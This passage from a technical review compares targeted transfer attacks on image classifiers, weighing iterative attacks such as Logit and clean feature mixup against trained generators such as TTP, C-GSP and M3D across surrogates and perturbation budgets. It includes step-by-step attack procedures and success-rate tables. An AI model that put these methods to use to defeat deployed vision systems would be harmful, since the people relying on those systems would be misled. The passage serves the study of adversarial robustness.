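| Diverse-input (random resizing) | 15.47 | 9.14 | 12.45 | 12.61 |
| Diverse-input with smoothing | 2.12 | 0.79 | 1.47 | 1.45 |
| Po+Trip | 19.43 | 12.01 | 14.41 | 15.10 |
| GAP (generator) | 71.72 | 58.47 | 64.89 | 61.82 |
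| CDA (generator) | 73.57 | 64.58 | 70.30 | 69.27 |
| TTP (generator) | 81.64 | 78.15 | 80.56 | 78.25 |

All three generators beat every iterative attack by at least 46 points on every victim. Two of the four victims, ResNet-152 and WideResNet-50-2, are closely related to the surrogate, but the gap is just as wide on the other two.

The paper's abstract reports a different result, that TTP is 16 times better than the iterative attack Po+Trip. This comes from a VGG-19 surrogate and a WideResNet victim, where TTP reached 32.63% and Po+Trip 2.01%. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and the same victim, TTP was only about 5 times better, but its lead was 63 percentage points instead of 31. The first ratio is so high because Po+Trip's result was close to zero.

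An iterative attack can also outperform Po+Trip by a ratio of this size. Weng and colleagues ran several attacks for 300 steps with VGG-16 as the surrogate and DenseNet-121 as the victim. Po+Trip succeeded on 0.5% of images and the Logit attack on 13.9%, about 28 times as many. TTP's headline result used a different surrogate-victim pair, but this result suggests that Po+Trip is an especially weak baseline on VGG surrogates.

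Naseer and colleagues compared TTP with feature-level attacks using the smaller protocol, with 450 source images per target. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, single-layer FDA reached 21.0%, multi-layer FDA 48.3%, CDA 75.68% and TTP 84.42%. TTP therefore led multi-layer FDA by 36 points. Both attacks need training for each target class, so this result doesn't compare a trained attack with a training-free one.

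It is unclear which multi-layer version scored 48.3%. Naseer and colleagues label it FDA(N), which in the original notation has no cross-entropy term. But Inkawhich and colleagues reported 38.6% without that term and 57.9% with it, and 48.3% is halfway between the two. The two papers use different images and targets, so either version could have produced the 48.3%. TTP's margin over 57.9% would be about 27 points.

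The supplement repeats the smaller protocol at ε = 32. Doubling the budget raised Po+Trip from 18.2% to 30.0% and TTP only from 84.4% to 87.0%, so TTP's lead narrowed from 66 points to 57. TTP was already close to its ceiling, so it had less room to improve than the iterative attack.

### How many steps the baselines ran

Both FDA papers report running all attacks, new and baseline, for 10 steps in the main tests. The comparison was even in step count, but a lead after 10 steps does not show which attack would end up stronger with more steps.

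In a longer test in the multi-layer paper, Inkawhich and colleagues started from random noise, removed the perturbation limit and allowed 200 steps. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, a plain iterative attack reached 10.1%, while FDA with four layers and cross-entropy reached 65.8%. The extra steps did not close the gap in this test, but the plain attack did not use random resizing, which Zhao and colleagues later found to be the most useful of the three standard techniques.

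Naseer and colleagues give no step counts for TTP's baselines, but say that they used the default settings or code of each attack's inventors. Yang and colleagues, who also followed the original settings, list 10 steps for the momentum attack and 20 for the diverse-input attack. If Naseer and colleagues used the same defaults, none of TTP's baselines ran for close to 300 steps.

Po+Trip's score supports the same conclusion. When Weng and colleagues tested Po+Trip from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, its success rate rose from 27.9% at 20 steps to 54.8% at 300. TTP's table reports 19.43%, which is lower than even the 20-step rate. This is only indirect evidence, because Weng and colleagues used different images and targets and combined Po+Trip with all three transfer techniques. But if the 300-step rate carried over to the ten fixed targets, TTP's lead over Po+Trip would shrink from 62 points to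 about 27 without any change to the iterative loss.

Besides the number of steps, the smoothing in TTP's comparison also left the attack far from its best. Adding it to the diverse-input attack cut success on DenseNet-121 from 15.47% to 2.12%, even though smoothing was part of the best combination in Zhao and colleagues' tests. A kernel much wider than the 5 × 5 one in those tests might explain the drop, since it would blur away the detail that a targeted attack needs.

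### Separating the loss from the generator

Unlike an iterative attack, TTP trains a generator and uses a new loss. Older generators help separate the effects of these two differences. GAP, which trains a generator with plain cross-entropy, reached 71.72% on DenseNet-121, 52 points above Po+Trip. TTP's lead over Po+Trip was 62 points. The remaining 10 points came from all of TTP's changes to the generator's training, including the matching losses, the augmented copies and the smoothing.

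Naseer and colleagues added these changes one at a time in an ablation. They used a ResNet-50 surrogate and a difficult victim, a VGG-16 trained on stylised images, which are photographs repainted with the textures of artworks so that the classifier has to rely on shape. The matching loss alone more than doubled the success rate of GAP and CDA. Smoothing increased it further, the augmented copies increased it by a large amount, and the neighbourhood loss added a little more. TTP trained for one pass through the training data beat GAP and CDA trained for 20 passes.

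According to the supplement, the augmented copies raised average success over ten targets from 17.8% to 30.3% on the stylised VGG-16 and from 63.5% to 78.8% on an ordinary one. The gain varied widely by target, so the average can depend heavily on a few classes. On the ordinary VGG-16, success for "hippopotamus" rose from 43.9% to 94.9%, while "grey owl" stayed at about 57%.

The ablation does not show whether the matching loss matters as much on ordinary victims, where most of the reported lead lies. To test this, Weng and colleagues trained generators with a ResNet-50 surrogate in TTP's setting but replaced the matching and neighbourhood losses with cross-entropy. They used it first in its standard form and then with the logits divided by a temperature of 5. They report keeping all other settings identical.

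| Training loss | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | WideResNet-50-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTP's losses | 97.02 | 81.64 | 78.15 | 80.56 | 78.25 | 83.12 |
| Cross-entropy | 97.15 | 78.96 | 70.44 | 76.22 | 78.24 | 80.20 |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 99.18 | 90.55 | 86.65 | 90.30 | 93.22 | 91.98 |

The published averages include the surrogate, where every loss does well. Over the four unseen victims alone, the average is 79.7% for TTP's losses, 76.0% for standard cross-entropy and 90.2% for cross-entropy at temperature 5. Matching real target pictures therefore added less than 4 points over standard cross-entropy, while changing only the temperature added 14.

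Together with the original table, this gives a rough breakdown of TTP's lead on DenseNet-121. Moving from Po+Trip to GAP adds 52 points. Moving from GAP to cross-entropy in TTP's setting adds 7, presumably from the augmented copies and the smoothing. The matching losses add fewer than 3. The breakdown combines results from two papers and assumes that Weng and colleagues kept the augmented copies, so the two smaller figures are approximate. The 52 points reflect both the benefit of a generator and the handicap of stopping the Po+Trip baseline early.

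TTP's row matches the numbers in its own paper to the last digit, so Weng and colleagues evidently copied them rather than retraining TTP. Small differences in training could account for part of the gap between TTP and the other two rows. Such differences are less of a concern when comparing the two cross-entropy rows, since the same team trained both.

Part of the explanation may be that TTP's loss sets a limit on how convincing an altered image can become. One half of the matching loss can be written as

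KL(Q‖P) = Σⱼ qⱼ log qⱼ − Σⱼ qⱼ log pⱼ.

The generator does not affect the first sum. The second sum is cross-entropy with the real picture's probabilities as the label, and its derivative with respect to the logit of class j is pⱼ − qⱼ. When the altered image gets the same probabilities as the real picture, the derivative is zero and this term no longer updates the generator. The other half of the loss, KL(P‖Q), reaches its minimum at the same point.

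With only two classes, if the surrogate gives a real target image a probability of 0.95, the altered image matches it at a logit margin of about 2.9. Under cross-entropy at T = 5, the softened probability reaches 0.95 only at a margin of 14.7, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows further. When the margin on the surrogate is larger, the victim can differ more from the surrogate and still predict the target.

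Temperature also changes which images the generator learns from. Generator training averages gradients over a batch, so gradient size matters, unlike in a sign step. Under standard cross-entropy, images that already fool the surrogate contribute very little to that average, but at T = 5 they continue to influence the generator.

The margin can't fully explain the results, because standard cross-entropy has no stopping point either, yet it did slightly worse than TTP's losses. The probabilities that a classifier assigns to related classes for real pictures may carry some useful information, or the neighbourhood loss may help.

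Cross-entropy also needs less data, because it does not compare altered images with pictures of the target. The 50,000 random ImageNet images used as sources would contain about 50 from any given class, but the loss does not treat them differently from the rest. When Weng and colleagues trained generators on 50,000 paintings instead, cross-entropy at T = 5 averaged 89.70% and TTP averaged 81.33%, with both averages again including the surrogate. The cross-entropy generator's only information about target classes such as fire truck and parachute came from the surrogate.

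These results make it unlikely that distribution matching explains TTP's success on ordinary victims. The later generators C-GSP and CGNC, which both use cross-entropy, are further evidence against that explanation. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Yang and colleagues found that one C-GSP generator did at least as well as eight separate TTP generators on all six victims they tried.

Matching still has one advantage over cross-entropy in that it works with a surrogate that has no output for the target class. Cross-entropy needs a classification layer to be added to such a surrogate. Naseer and colleagues trained TTP on the features of MoCo, a network that learns from images without labels, and it still beat GAP and CDA, which used surrogates trained with labels. Matching may also have an advantage with the stylised VGG-16, which Weng and colleagues did not test.

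The same temperature helps both families of attack. For transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it raised the iterative attack's success rate from 42.7% to 77.8% and the generator's from 78.96% to 90.55%. The iterative attack was tested on the 1,000 contest images with assigned targets and the generator on ten fixed targets, so the difference between their rates doesn't measure the generator's lead. But the iterative attack gained about 35 points and the generator about 12, so a comparison using standard cross-entropy for both would favour the generator.

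## Direct comparisons with a shared ResNet-50 surrogate

TTP's lead over iterative attacks nearly disappears once the iterative attack uses the logit loss and runs for 300 steps. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, a DenseNet-121 victim and ε = 16, the lead shrinks from 62 percentage points in TTP's original table to about 4. At ε = 8, the Logit attack beats TTP on DenseNet-121 and matches it on VGG-16. At ε = 16, several newer iterative attacks match or beat TTP on these two victims, though all except one do worse than TTP on Inception-v3 and Swin, whose architectures are less similar to the surrogate's.

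### Logit against TTP

Zhao and colleagues ran both attacks on the 1,000 contest images with ten fixed target classes and a ResNet-50 surrogate. They paired every image with every target, so each success rate covers roughly 10,000 attacks. The comparison did not control for training data, which only TTP needs.

| Budget | Attack | DenseNet-121 (%) | VGG-16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 16 | TTP | 79.6 | 78.6 |
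| | Logit | 75.9 | 72.5 |
| ε = 8 | TTP | 37.5 | 46.7 |
| | Logit | 44.5 | 46.8 |

TTP performed about as well here as in its own paper, where Naseer and colleagues measured 81.6% on DenseNet-121 and 78.8% on VGG-16 with a much larger set of images. TTP's lead therefore shrank because the iterative baseline was stronger, with Logit reaching 75.9% compared with 19.4% for Po+Trip in the original table.

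Each success rate comes from about 10,000 attacks, so the choice of images adds little uncertainty. The choice of targets adds more, because there are only ten and they differ widely in difficulty. In Naseer and colleagues' results on VGG-16, TTP's success ranged from 57% to 95% depending on the target class. If the ten classes were a random sample, that spread would give TTP's average a standard error of about 4 points. The difference between two attacks on the same ten classes may vary less, but checking this would require the Logit attack's results for each class, and Zhao and colleagues report only averages. TTP's leads of 3.7 and 6.1 points at ε = 16 might therefore change noticeably with ten other classes. The two attacks are effectively tied on VGG-16 at ε = 8, where Logit leads by 0.1 points, or about ten attacks in 10,000.

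Zhao and colleagues described the Logit attack's results more confidently as they revised their paper. In the December 2020 abstract, they called its performance "comparable to the state of the art". They must have meant older attacks, since TTP appeared only in March 2021. In the May 2021 version, they added the TTP test at ε = 16 and again called the results comparable, with "slightly better performance on average" for Logit. Those averages, 86.4% for Logit and 85.2% for TTP, include two results from an ensemble of ResNets, where Logit was well ahead. With ResNet-50 alone, Logit averaged 74.2% and TTP 79.1%.

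A workshop abstract from the same year reported "state-of-the-art performance" for the logit loss. The final version, from October 2021, added the test at ε = 8, and its abstract claims "even better results than the resource-intensive state of the art". Its body text still describes the results at ε = 16 as comparable.

With a single ResNet-50 surrogate, the results support calling TTP and Logit "comparable". TTP won both tests at ε = 16, while Logit won one at ε = 8 and tied the other. Across all four tests, TTP averaged 60.6% and Logit 59.9%. "Even better" fits the ensemble results and a separate test against FDA, though few attackers would be interested in the conditions of the FDA test.

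### Logit against the Feature Distribution Attack

FDA's code was not public, so Zhao and colleagues could not run it on their own images. Instead, they used the success rates that Inkawhich and colleagues had published for FDA(4)+xent, the version with four layers and a cross-entropy term, in an unbounded 200-step test. Zhao and colleagues ran three simple iterative attacks without momentum under the same conditions. The rates for these attacks are averages over 4,000 images, each with a random target.

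| Attack | ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 (%) | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FDA(4)+xent (published figures) | 65.8 | 48.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 69.3 | 54.1 |
| Po+Trip | 88.1 | 67.8 |
| Logit | 84.1 | 74.2 |

All three iterative attacks beat FDA, even the one that used ordinary cross-entropy. The plain iterative attack in the original test had reached only 10.1% on DenseNet-121, probably because it lacked the random resizing and gradient smoothing of the newer attacks. FDA's figure also appears to come from an attack without these techniques. The test therefore shows that simple techniques can make up for the lack of trained probes on middle layers, but it doesn't show how well FDA would do with the same techniques.

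The ranking might also differ under a normal perturbation limit. On DenseNet-121, Po+Trip beat Logit by 4 points without a limit but trailed it by 18 points at ε = 16, with momentum and 300 steps. If removing the limit can reverse the order of two iterative attacks, FDA's rank in the unbounded test is weak evidence of its rank at ε = 16.

Naseer and colleagues later tested FDA at ε = 16. Their supplement reports that a multi-layer version reached 37.5% on ResNet-152 and 32.1% on VGG-19, in addition to the 48.3% on DenseNet-121 already mentioned. The iterative methods in the same table include two techniques that change how gradients pass back through the surrogate. One gives more weight to gradients that pass through skip connections, and the other treats some of the network's non-linear operations as linear. Together they reached 34.5% on DenseNet-121. However, none of the iterative methods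 compared with FDA used the logit loss.

No paper appears to test FDA directly against the Logit attack at ε = 16. The two later papers discussed below both describe FDA but compare their own attacks only with generators. In separate papers, the best version of FDA reached 57.9% on DenseNet-121 and 43.5% on VGG-16 after 10 steps, while Logit reached 72.5% and 62.7% after 300 steps. The images and targets differ, and FDA might improve with more steps. Logit is probably the stronger attack at ε = 16, but the size of its advantage is unknown.

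### Averaging, local blocks and mixed features

Two later papers compared improved iterative attacks with TTP and C-GSP, again using a ResNet-50 surrogate and ten fixed targets. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* introduced averaging along fine-tuning, a short, four-step second stage that can follow any iterative attack.

1. Attack: run the Logit attack, or another iterative attack, for 160 steps.
2. Weigh the features: choose a middle layer of the surrogate and measure how strongly each feature there supports the target class. The measure is the gradient of the target's logit, averaged over copies of the image with random patches masked out. Call the result Δₜ. Measure in the same way how strongly the original image's features support its original class, and call this Δₒ.
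3. Fine-tune: take further gradient steps to increase Σ (Δₜ − 0.2 · Δₒ) · f(x′), where f(x′) is the layer's output. This strengthens the features that support the target and weakens those that support the original class.
4. Average: after five warm-up steps, take a weighted average of the next ten versions of the image. Each version counts 0.8 times as much as the one after it.

With these weights, the last version contributes about 22% of the final image and the first about 3%. If every version stays within the perturbation budget, so does their average.

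The idea of averaging comes from neural network training, where averaging several late versions of a network often improves accuracy on new data. During fine-tuning, the image tends to move around the edge of a region where other classifiers also give the target a high score. Averaging moves the image closer to the region's center, where small differences between surrogate and victim should matter less. Plots of the target's average logit on three other classifiers showed this pattern for most of the 20 images examined.

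In a test with random targets, averaging along the fine-tuning path raised the Logit attack's success rate from 70.0% to 78.6% on DenseNet-121 and from 9.1% to 18.7% on Inception-v3. The version without fine-tuning ran for 200 steps, so extra steps do not explain the gain. The second stage, fine-tuning, uses a middle layer, as FDA does, but it needs no trained probes and no images other than the one being attacked.

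Zeng and colleagues looked at a different reason for failed transfer. Two classifiers may rely on different parts of an image to recognise the same target class, so a pattern that works on the surrogate can lie outside the area that matters to the victim. Their "everywhere" scheme aims to put the target in many places at once. At each step, it divides the image into a 4 × 4 grid, picks nine blocks at random and places each on an otherwise blank image. The attack then pushes these nine images and the full image towards the target together, so the surrogate processes ten images per step instead of one.

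To check the idea, they used attention maps, which estimate how much each area of an image contributes to a class's score. With a VGG-16 surrogate and the cross-entropy loss, the surrogate's main area for the target covered 38% of DenseNet-121's. This rose to 64% with the everywhere scheme. The scheme evidently spreads the target over more of the image, as intended. But a larger area would cover more of any other area too, so this result does not prove that the overlap causes the better transfer.

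They also combined the everywhere scheme with clean feature mixup, an iterative attack from 2023. While optimising an image, this attack mixes features from other, unaltered images in the same batch into the surrogate's internal layers. The target pattern has to remain recognisable despite these competing features, which favours patterns that do not depend on one exact internal state of the surrogate. The attack needs a few additional images but no training. With random targets and a ResNet-50 surrogate, clean feature mixup averaged 60.9% over four victims on its own and 69.8% with the everywhere scheme. Logit averaged 38.6% on its own and 49.7% with the scheme.

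### The results by victim

The same four researchers wrote both papers. They downloaded the ten generators that TTP's inventors had released, one for each target class, and trained their own C-GSP generator for all ten classes. The table gives the targeted success rates at ε = 16 for TTP, C-GSP and some of the iterative attacks. SupHigh is the attack that also lowers rival classes' logits.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) | VGG-16 (%) | Swin (%) |
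|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, averaging | 23.2 | 78.8 | 75.2 | not tested |
| SupHigh, averaging | 24.4 | 80.5 | 77.7 | not tested |
| Logit, everywhere | 22.8 | 83.1 | 74.0 | 35.8 |
| SupHigh, everywhere | 19.0 | 87.5 | 85.5 | 39.4 |
| Clean feature mixup, everywhere | 59.0 | 93.7 | 90.0 | 59.3 |
| TTP | 39.8 | 79.5 | 75.4 | 44.6 |
| C-GSP | 30.1 | 67.5 | 57.0 | 34.4 |

Across the three victim models in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, TTP averages 64.9%, Logit with averaging 59.1% and C-GSP 51.5%. Almost all of TTP's lead of nearly 6 points over Logit comes from Inception-v3, where it is 16.6 points ahead. It leads by less than one point on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16.

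Zeng and colleagues added Swin as a fourth victim. Across the four, TTP averages 59.8%, Logit with the everywhere scheme 53.9% and C-GSP 47.3%. TTP again leads Logit by about 6 points on average. It leads by 17 points on Inception-v3, 9 on Swin and 1 on VGG-16, but trails by nearly 4 on DenseNet-121. With only four victims, the average depends heavily on the choice of victims. Replacing Swin with another DenseNet could have erased most of the lead, and replacing VGG-16 with another transformer could have increased it.

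C-GSP follows a similar pattern. It trails Logit with the everywhere scheme by 16 points on DenseNet-121 and 17 on VGG-16, but is almost level on Swin and leads by 7 on Inception-v3. Both generators do relatively better on the victims that are hardest to attack from ResNet-50. This may be because a generator has to find changes that work on thousands of images and so learns patterns that depend less on the surrogate, though neither paper tested this explanation.

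Iterative attacks can also have this strength, whatever its cause. Clean feature mixup with the everywhere scheme averaged 75.5% and beat TTP on all four victims, by 19 points on Inception-v3 and by 14 to 15 on each of the others. It might beat TTP even without the everywhere scheme. On its own, it averaged 60.9% with random targets, slightly more than TTP's 59.8% with the ten fixed targets. Every iterative attack that Zeng and colleagues tested with the everywhere scheme on both kinds of target averaged higher on the fixed ones.

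The breakdown also changes how to read the original Logit test. Zhao and colleagues compared Logit with TTP only on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, where iterative attacks do well. In their other tests, Logit reached 9.4% on Inception-v3 from ResNet-50. That test used assigned rather than fixed targets, but even the improved versions of Logit reached only about 23% on Inception-v3 with the ten fixed targets, while TTP reached 39.8%. If the comparison had included Inception-v3, TTP would almost certainly have had a large lead on it, and it would have been harder to call the two methods "comparable" on average across all the victims.

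Both later papers improved only the iterative attacks. Their TTP generators dated from 2021, and neither paper included CGNC, a newer text-guided generator. Weng and colleagues had also already trained a stronger single-target generator, using cross-entropy at a temperature of 5. If its 9-point gain over TTP on DenseNet-121 carried over to the 1,000 contest images, the generator would beat Logit with either improvement on that model and come close to clean feature mixup with the everywhere scheme.

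The improvements to iterative attacks could also be applied to generators. Training could feed the surrogate separate blocks of the altered image, or mix other images' features into the surrogate's layers. It is unclear whether this would help, but the results compare newer iterative attacks with older generators, so they do not establish what each family can achieve with equal effort.

The two tables of generator results are also not fully independent. At ε = 16, both papers report identical TTP and C-GSP figures for Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and VGG-16, so the researchers evidently reused one set of measurements. The test by Zhao and colleagues provides some outside confirmation for TTP, with 79.6% against 79.5% on DenseNet-121 and 78.6% against 75.4% on VGG-16. C-GSP has no such check because its inventors did not use a ResNet-50 surrogate.

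All these comparisons use only ten targets. Zeng and colleagues note that testing TTP with random targets on their four surrogates would take 4,000 generators. This also rules out testing TTP on the hardest targets, the classes to which a classifier assigns the lowest probability for each image. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the average for Logit with the everywhere scheme fell from 49.7% to 36.1% on those targets, and TTP's might fall by more or less.

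### Smaller perturbations

Zhao and colleagues expected the ranking to change at ε = 8. They argued that TTP relies heavily on semantic patterns, visible shapes and textures that resemble the target class, and that these patterns need a large enough perturbation budget. A generator for "fire truck" might add faint panels and ladders across a photograph. With half the budget, the panels have at most half the contrast, and the victim model may again recognise what the photograph shows. The results fit this prediction. When the budget was halved, TTP lost 42 points and Logit lost 31 on DenseNet-121, and they lost 32 and 26 on VGG-16.

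There is good evidence that generators produce such patterns. Yang and colleagues took the perturbations from a C-GSP generator trained on Inception-v3, stretched them to the full range of pixel values and gave them to other classifiers without the photographs. Average confidence in the target class was 0.46 for DenseNet-201, 0.44 for Inception-v4 and 0.35 for ResNet-152. With perturbations from a momentum attack, it stayed below 0.01. The supplement to *Two Heads Are Better Than One* compares perturbations for the target "hippopotamus" side by side. Those from TTP are easier for a person to notice than those from the iterative attacks, which look more like noise.

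But the Logit attack also produces patterns: Zhao and colleagues found recognisable features of the target class in its unbounded images. The momentum attack that Yang and colleagues used for contrast ran for only 10 steps. The two families differ in degree, and nobody has measured whether the attacks with the clearest patterns also lose the most when the budget shrinks.

The later comparison at ε = 8 seems at first to support the explanation strongly:

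| Attack | Inception-v3 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) | VGG-16 (%) | Average at ε = 8 (%) | Average at ε = 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, averaging | 2.7 | 44.8 | 44.4 | 30.6 | 59.1 |
| SupHigh, averaging | 3.7 | 48.3 | 47.1 | 33.0 | 60.9 |
| TTP | 5.7 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 29.5 | 64.9 |
| C-GSP | 0.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 6.3 | 51.5 |

Logit with averaging kept 52% of its average success, TTP 45% and C-GSP 12%. TTP lost its overall lead but remained ahead on Inception-v3, where every attack almost completely failed. Logit's advantage on DenseNet-121 does not seem to depend on the second stage, since the plain Logit attack reached 44.5% in the test by Zhao and colleagues.

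Another possible cause is that the generators were trained for a different perturbation budget. An iterative attack run at ε = 8 searches for the best changes within that budget, whereas a generator learns during training which changes work within its budget. Naseer and colleagues list ε among the inputs to TTP's training. A generator trained at ε = 16 and then used at ε = 8 therefore produces changes suited to the larger budget.

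Suppose a generator trained at ε = 16 changes three pixel values by +16, +6 and −12. Clipping the changes to fit ε = 8 gives +8, +6 and −8, so the second change grows from about a third of the largest to three quarters of it. Halving all the changes gives +8, +3 and −6, which keeps the proportions but weakens the whole pattern. A generator trained at ε = 8 could have produced three quite different values.

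*Two Heads Are Better Than One* almost certainly used the same generators at ε = 16 and ε = 8. The researchers reported results at both budgets but downloaded only ten TTP generators for ten targets, and they describe training only one C-GSP generator. TTP generators are easy to reuse at a smaller budget because clipping is the last step and a user can lower the limit. For C-GSP, whose output is ε · tanh(f), the paper does not specify whether the researchers clipped the perturbation or replaced 16 with 8 in the formula.

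Zhao and colleagues do not mention any retraining either. Their TTP results at ε = 8, 37.5% and 46.7%, are close to the 38.6% and 44.2% in the later paper, which is consistent with both teams having used the same released generators. So both published tests in which TTP loses its lead at ε = 8 probably put it at a disadvantage that the iterative attacks did not have.

Reuse alone can't explain everything, since TTP and C-GSP lost such different shares of their success. The C-GSP generator may have been unusually sensitive to a change of budget, or something may have gone wrong in applying it. Yang and colleagues found a much smaller decline in their own test, which used an Inception-v3 surrogate:

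| Victim | Attack | ε = 16 (%) | ε = 12 (%) | ε = 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | C-GSP | 61.9 | 53.7 | 36.1 |
| | Logit | 4.4 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-152 | C-GSP | 49.6 | 31.0 | 16.3 |
| | Logit | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

C-GSP kept 58% of its success on VGG-16 and 33% on ResNet-152, compared with 18% on VGG-16 in the later paper. It also stayed far ahead of Logit at every budget. This does not clearly contradict the later paper, because Inception-v3 is a poor surrogate for iterative attacks and Logit's success rate was already low. The C-GSP figures at ε = 16 are well above the 45.0% and 41.6% in Yang and colleagues' main test with eight targets, so this test probably used different targets or a different version of the generator. They do not say whether they retrained the generator for each budget. Still, their result shows that a smaller budget does not always make a C-GSP generator's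 success rate collapse.

With a ResNet-50 surrogate, generators trained for ε = 16 lose their lead when used at ε = 8. This matters to an attacker who has only the released generators, but it doesn't show that the generator approach needs a large budget, which is the conclusion usually drawn. Training ten TTP generators at ε = 8 and repeating the test on the same images would separate the effect of the smaller budget from the effect of reusing generators trained for a larger one.

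Such a test would be useful because researchers increasingly work with smaller perturbations. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) notes that recent attacks and benchmarks have moved from ε = 16 to 8 and even 4, partly because 16 is now relatively easy for strong attacks, and it uses 4 as its main setting. The direct comparisons of TTP with long-running iterative attacks do not go below 8.

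## How the choice of surrogate changes the ranking

Generators regain a clear lead when the surrogate is a VGG or an Inception network. When the attacker uses four ResNets together, the Logit attack beats TTP by up to 29 percentage points. A ResNet-50 trained to withstand very small perturbations is a much better surrogate for iterative attacks than an ordinary one, but no one appears to have trained a generator on such a network.

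The tests in which Logit came close to TTP all used ResNet surrogates, which suit iterative attacks unusually well. From ResNet-50, Logit reaches 62.7% on VGG-16. In the opposite direction, Zhao and colleagues measured only 11.2%. The same two architectures take part in both tests, so dissimilarity between them can't explain the difference. Nor is ResNet-50 an especially hard victim, since Logit reached 43.7% on it from DenseNet-121, compared with 38.7% on VGG-16. VGG-16 is simply a poor surrogate, and Inception-v3 is worse:

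| Surrogate and victim | 20 steps (%) | 100 steps (%) | 300 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 to ResNet-50 | 3.3 | 8.7 | 11.2 |
| VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 | 3.6 | 11.7 | 13.2 |
| VGG-16 to Inception-v3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Inception-v3 to VGG-16 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

More steps help here too, but the success rate starts very low. Weng and colleagues' five-run averages are similar for VGG-16 to ResNet-50 (11.6%) and lower for Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 (3.0%). Zhao and colleagues suggest that the skip connections in ResNet and DenseNet make perturbations transfer better.

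### VGG surrogates

TTP reached 45.87% from VGG-19 to ResNet-50 in the original tests by Naseer and colleagues, about four times Logit's rate from VGG-16. The two figures come from different images and targets, so the 35-point gap is only a rough guide to TTP's lead.

A safer comparison is how much of its own success each attack keeps when the surrogate changes from ResNet-50 to a VGG, with DenseNet-121 as the victim. The VGG is VGG-16 for Logit and VGG-19 for the other attacks.

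| Attack | From ResNet-50 (%) | From VGG (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 72.5 | 13.2 | 18 |
| Po+Trip | 19.4 | 4.6 | 24 |
| GAP (generator) | 71.7 | 16.2 | 23 |
| CDA (generator) | 73.6 | 16.3 | 22 |
| TTP (generator) | 81.6 | 45.8 | 56 |
| M3D (generator) | 94.4 | 79.5 | 84 |

With a poor surrogate, GAP and CDA lose about as much as the iterative attacks, so training a generator is not enough to compensate. Some part of TTP's training does compensate, whether the matching losses, the augmented copies or the smoothing. The matching losses added little with a ResNet-50 surrogate, but the test that isolated them did not cover VGG, where they may matter more. Feature-level attacks depend on the surrogate at least as heavily. In the smaller version of the ten-class test, multi-layer FDA fell from 48.3% to 6.0% when the surrogate changed.

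M3D, the attack in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, trains its surrogate alongside the generator. It starts with two pretrained classifiers of the same architecture and trains them further to label unaltered images correctly while disagreeing as much as possible about the generator's images. The generator learns to make both classifiers predict the target, so a pattern that exploits a quirk of one classifier soon stops working.

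An ablation with ResNet-50 measures the two changes separately. Replacing one fixed surrogate with two trainable ones raised success on ordinary victims by 1 to 6 points. Training the two surrogates to disagree added another 9 to 16 points. The full method reached 81.91% success when transferring from VGG-19 to ResNet-50.

M3D's result shows that a VGG architecture can support strong targeted attacks, but the comparison isn't on equal terms. M3D needs labelled images to retrain its surrogates, and its iterative baselines come from TTP's original table, which doesn't include the Logit attack. An iterative attack might also do better on M3D's retrained classifiers than on an ordinary VGG-19.

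*Any Target Can be Offense* (2024) comes closer to a matched test. It introduces GAKer, a multi-target generator that takes a picture of the target class as input, so it can target classes it was not trained on. The iterative baseline is SU, which adds a term to the Logit attack to favour patterns that do not depend on a single image. SU ran for 300 steps at ε = 16. GAKer and two other multi-target generators, C-GSP and ESMA, each covered 200 target classes with one network. TTP would have needed 200 networks per surrogate, so the researchers trained it for only ten of the classes and also tested GAKer on those ten.

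The published averages include the surrogate itself, on which most attacks succeed nearly every time. The averages below exclude it and cover the other seven models, three of which are transformers.

| Attack | VGG-19 surrogate (%) | DenseNet-121 surrogate (%) | ResNet-50 surrogate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SU (iterative) | 11.9 | 31.8 | 41.7 |
| C-GSP | 15.4 | 29.8 | 35.6 |
| ESMA | 16.3 | 24.5 | 56.5 |
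| GAKer | 16.0 | 44.9 | 53.3 |
| GAKer, ten classes | 15.8 | 54.6 | 60.7 |
| TTP, ten classes | 28.2 | 60.1 | 52.9 |

SU beats C-GSP with a ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121 surrogate but loses to it with VGG-19. SU beats ESMA with DenseNet-121 but trails it by 15 points with ResNet-50. A paper that tested only one surrogate could have ranked SU above or below either method, depending on the surrogate it used.

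With VGG-19 as the surrogate, the multi-target generators lead SU by only 3 to 4 points on average. Against ResNet-50, SU reached 26.4% and the three generators reached 27.3% to 30.0%. TTP reached 50.1% on ten target classes. Easier targets probably don't explain its lead, because GAKer did no better on those ten classes than on all 200. Training a separate network for each class, as TTP does, seems to help most when the surrogate is poor. On the same ten classes, TTP leads GAKer by 12 points with VGG-19 as the surrogate but trails it by 8 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

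The choice of the 200 classes may have favoured the multi-target generators. The paper recommends picking classes that look as different as possible, which raised GAKer's transfer from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 by 16.5 points over a random choice. An iterative attack handles each target separately, so it has no comparable reason to benefit. GAKer also did much worse on the 800 classes it wasn't trained on, reaching 11.1% from VGG-19 to ResNet-50. SU needs no training for any class, but on those 800 the paper tested it only against two multimodal chat models, not ordinary classifiers.

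Stronger iterative attacks close part of the gap. Zeng and colleagues measured these rates from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 after 200 steps, with random targets:

| Attack | Without the everywhere scheme (%) | With it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 10.6 | 21.8 |
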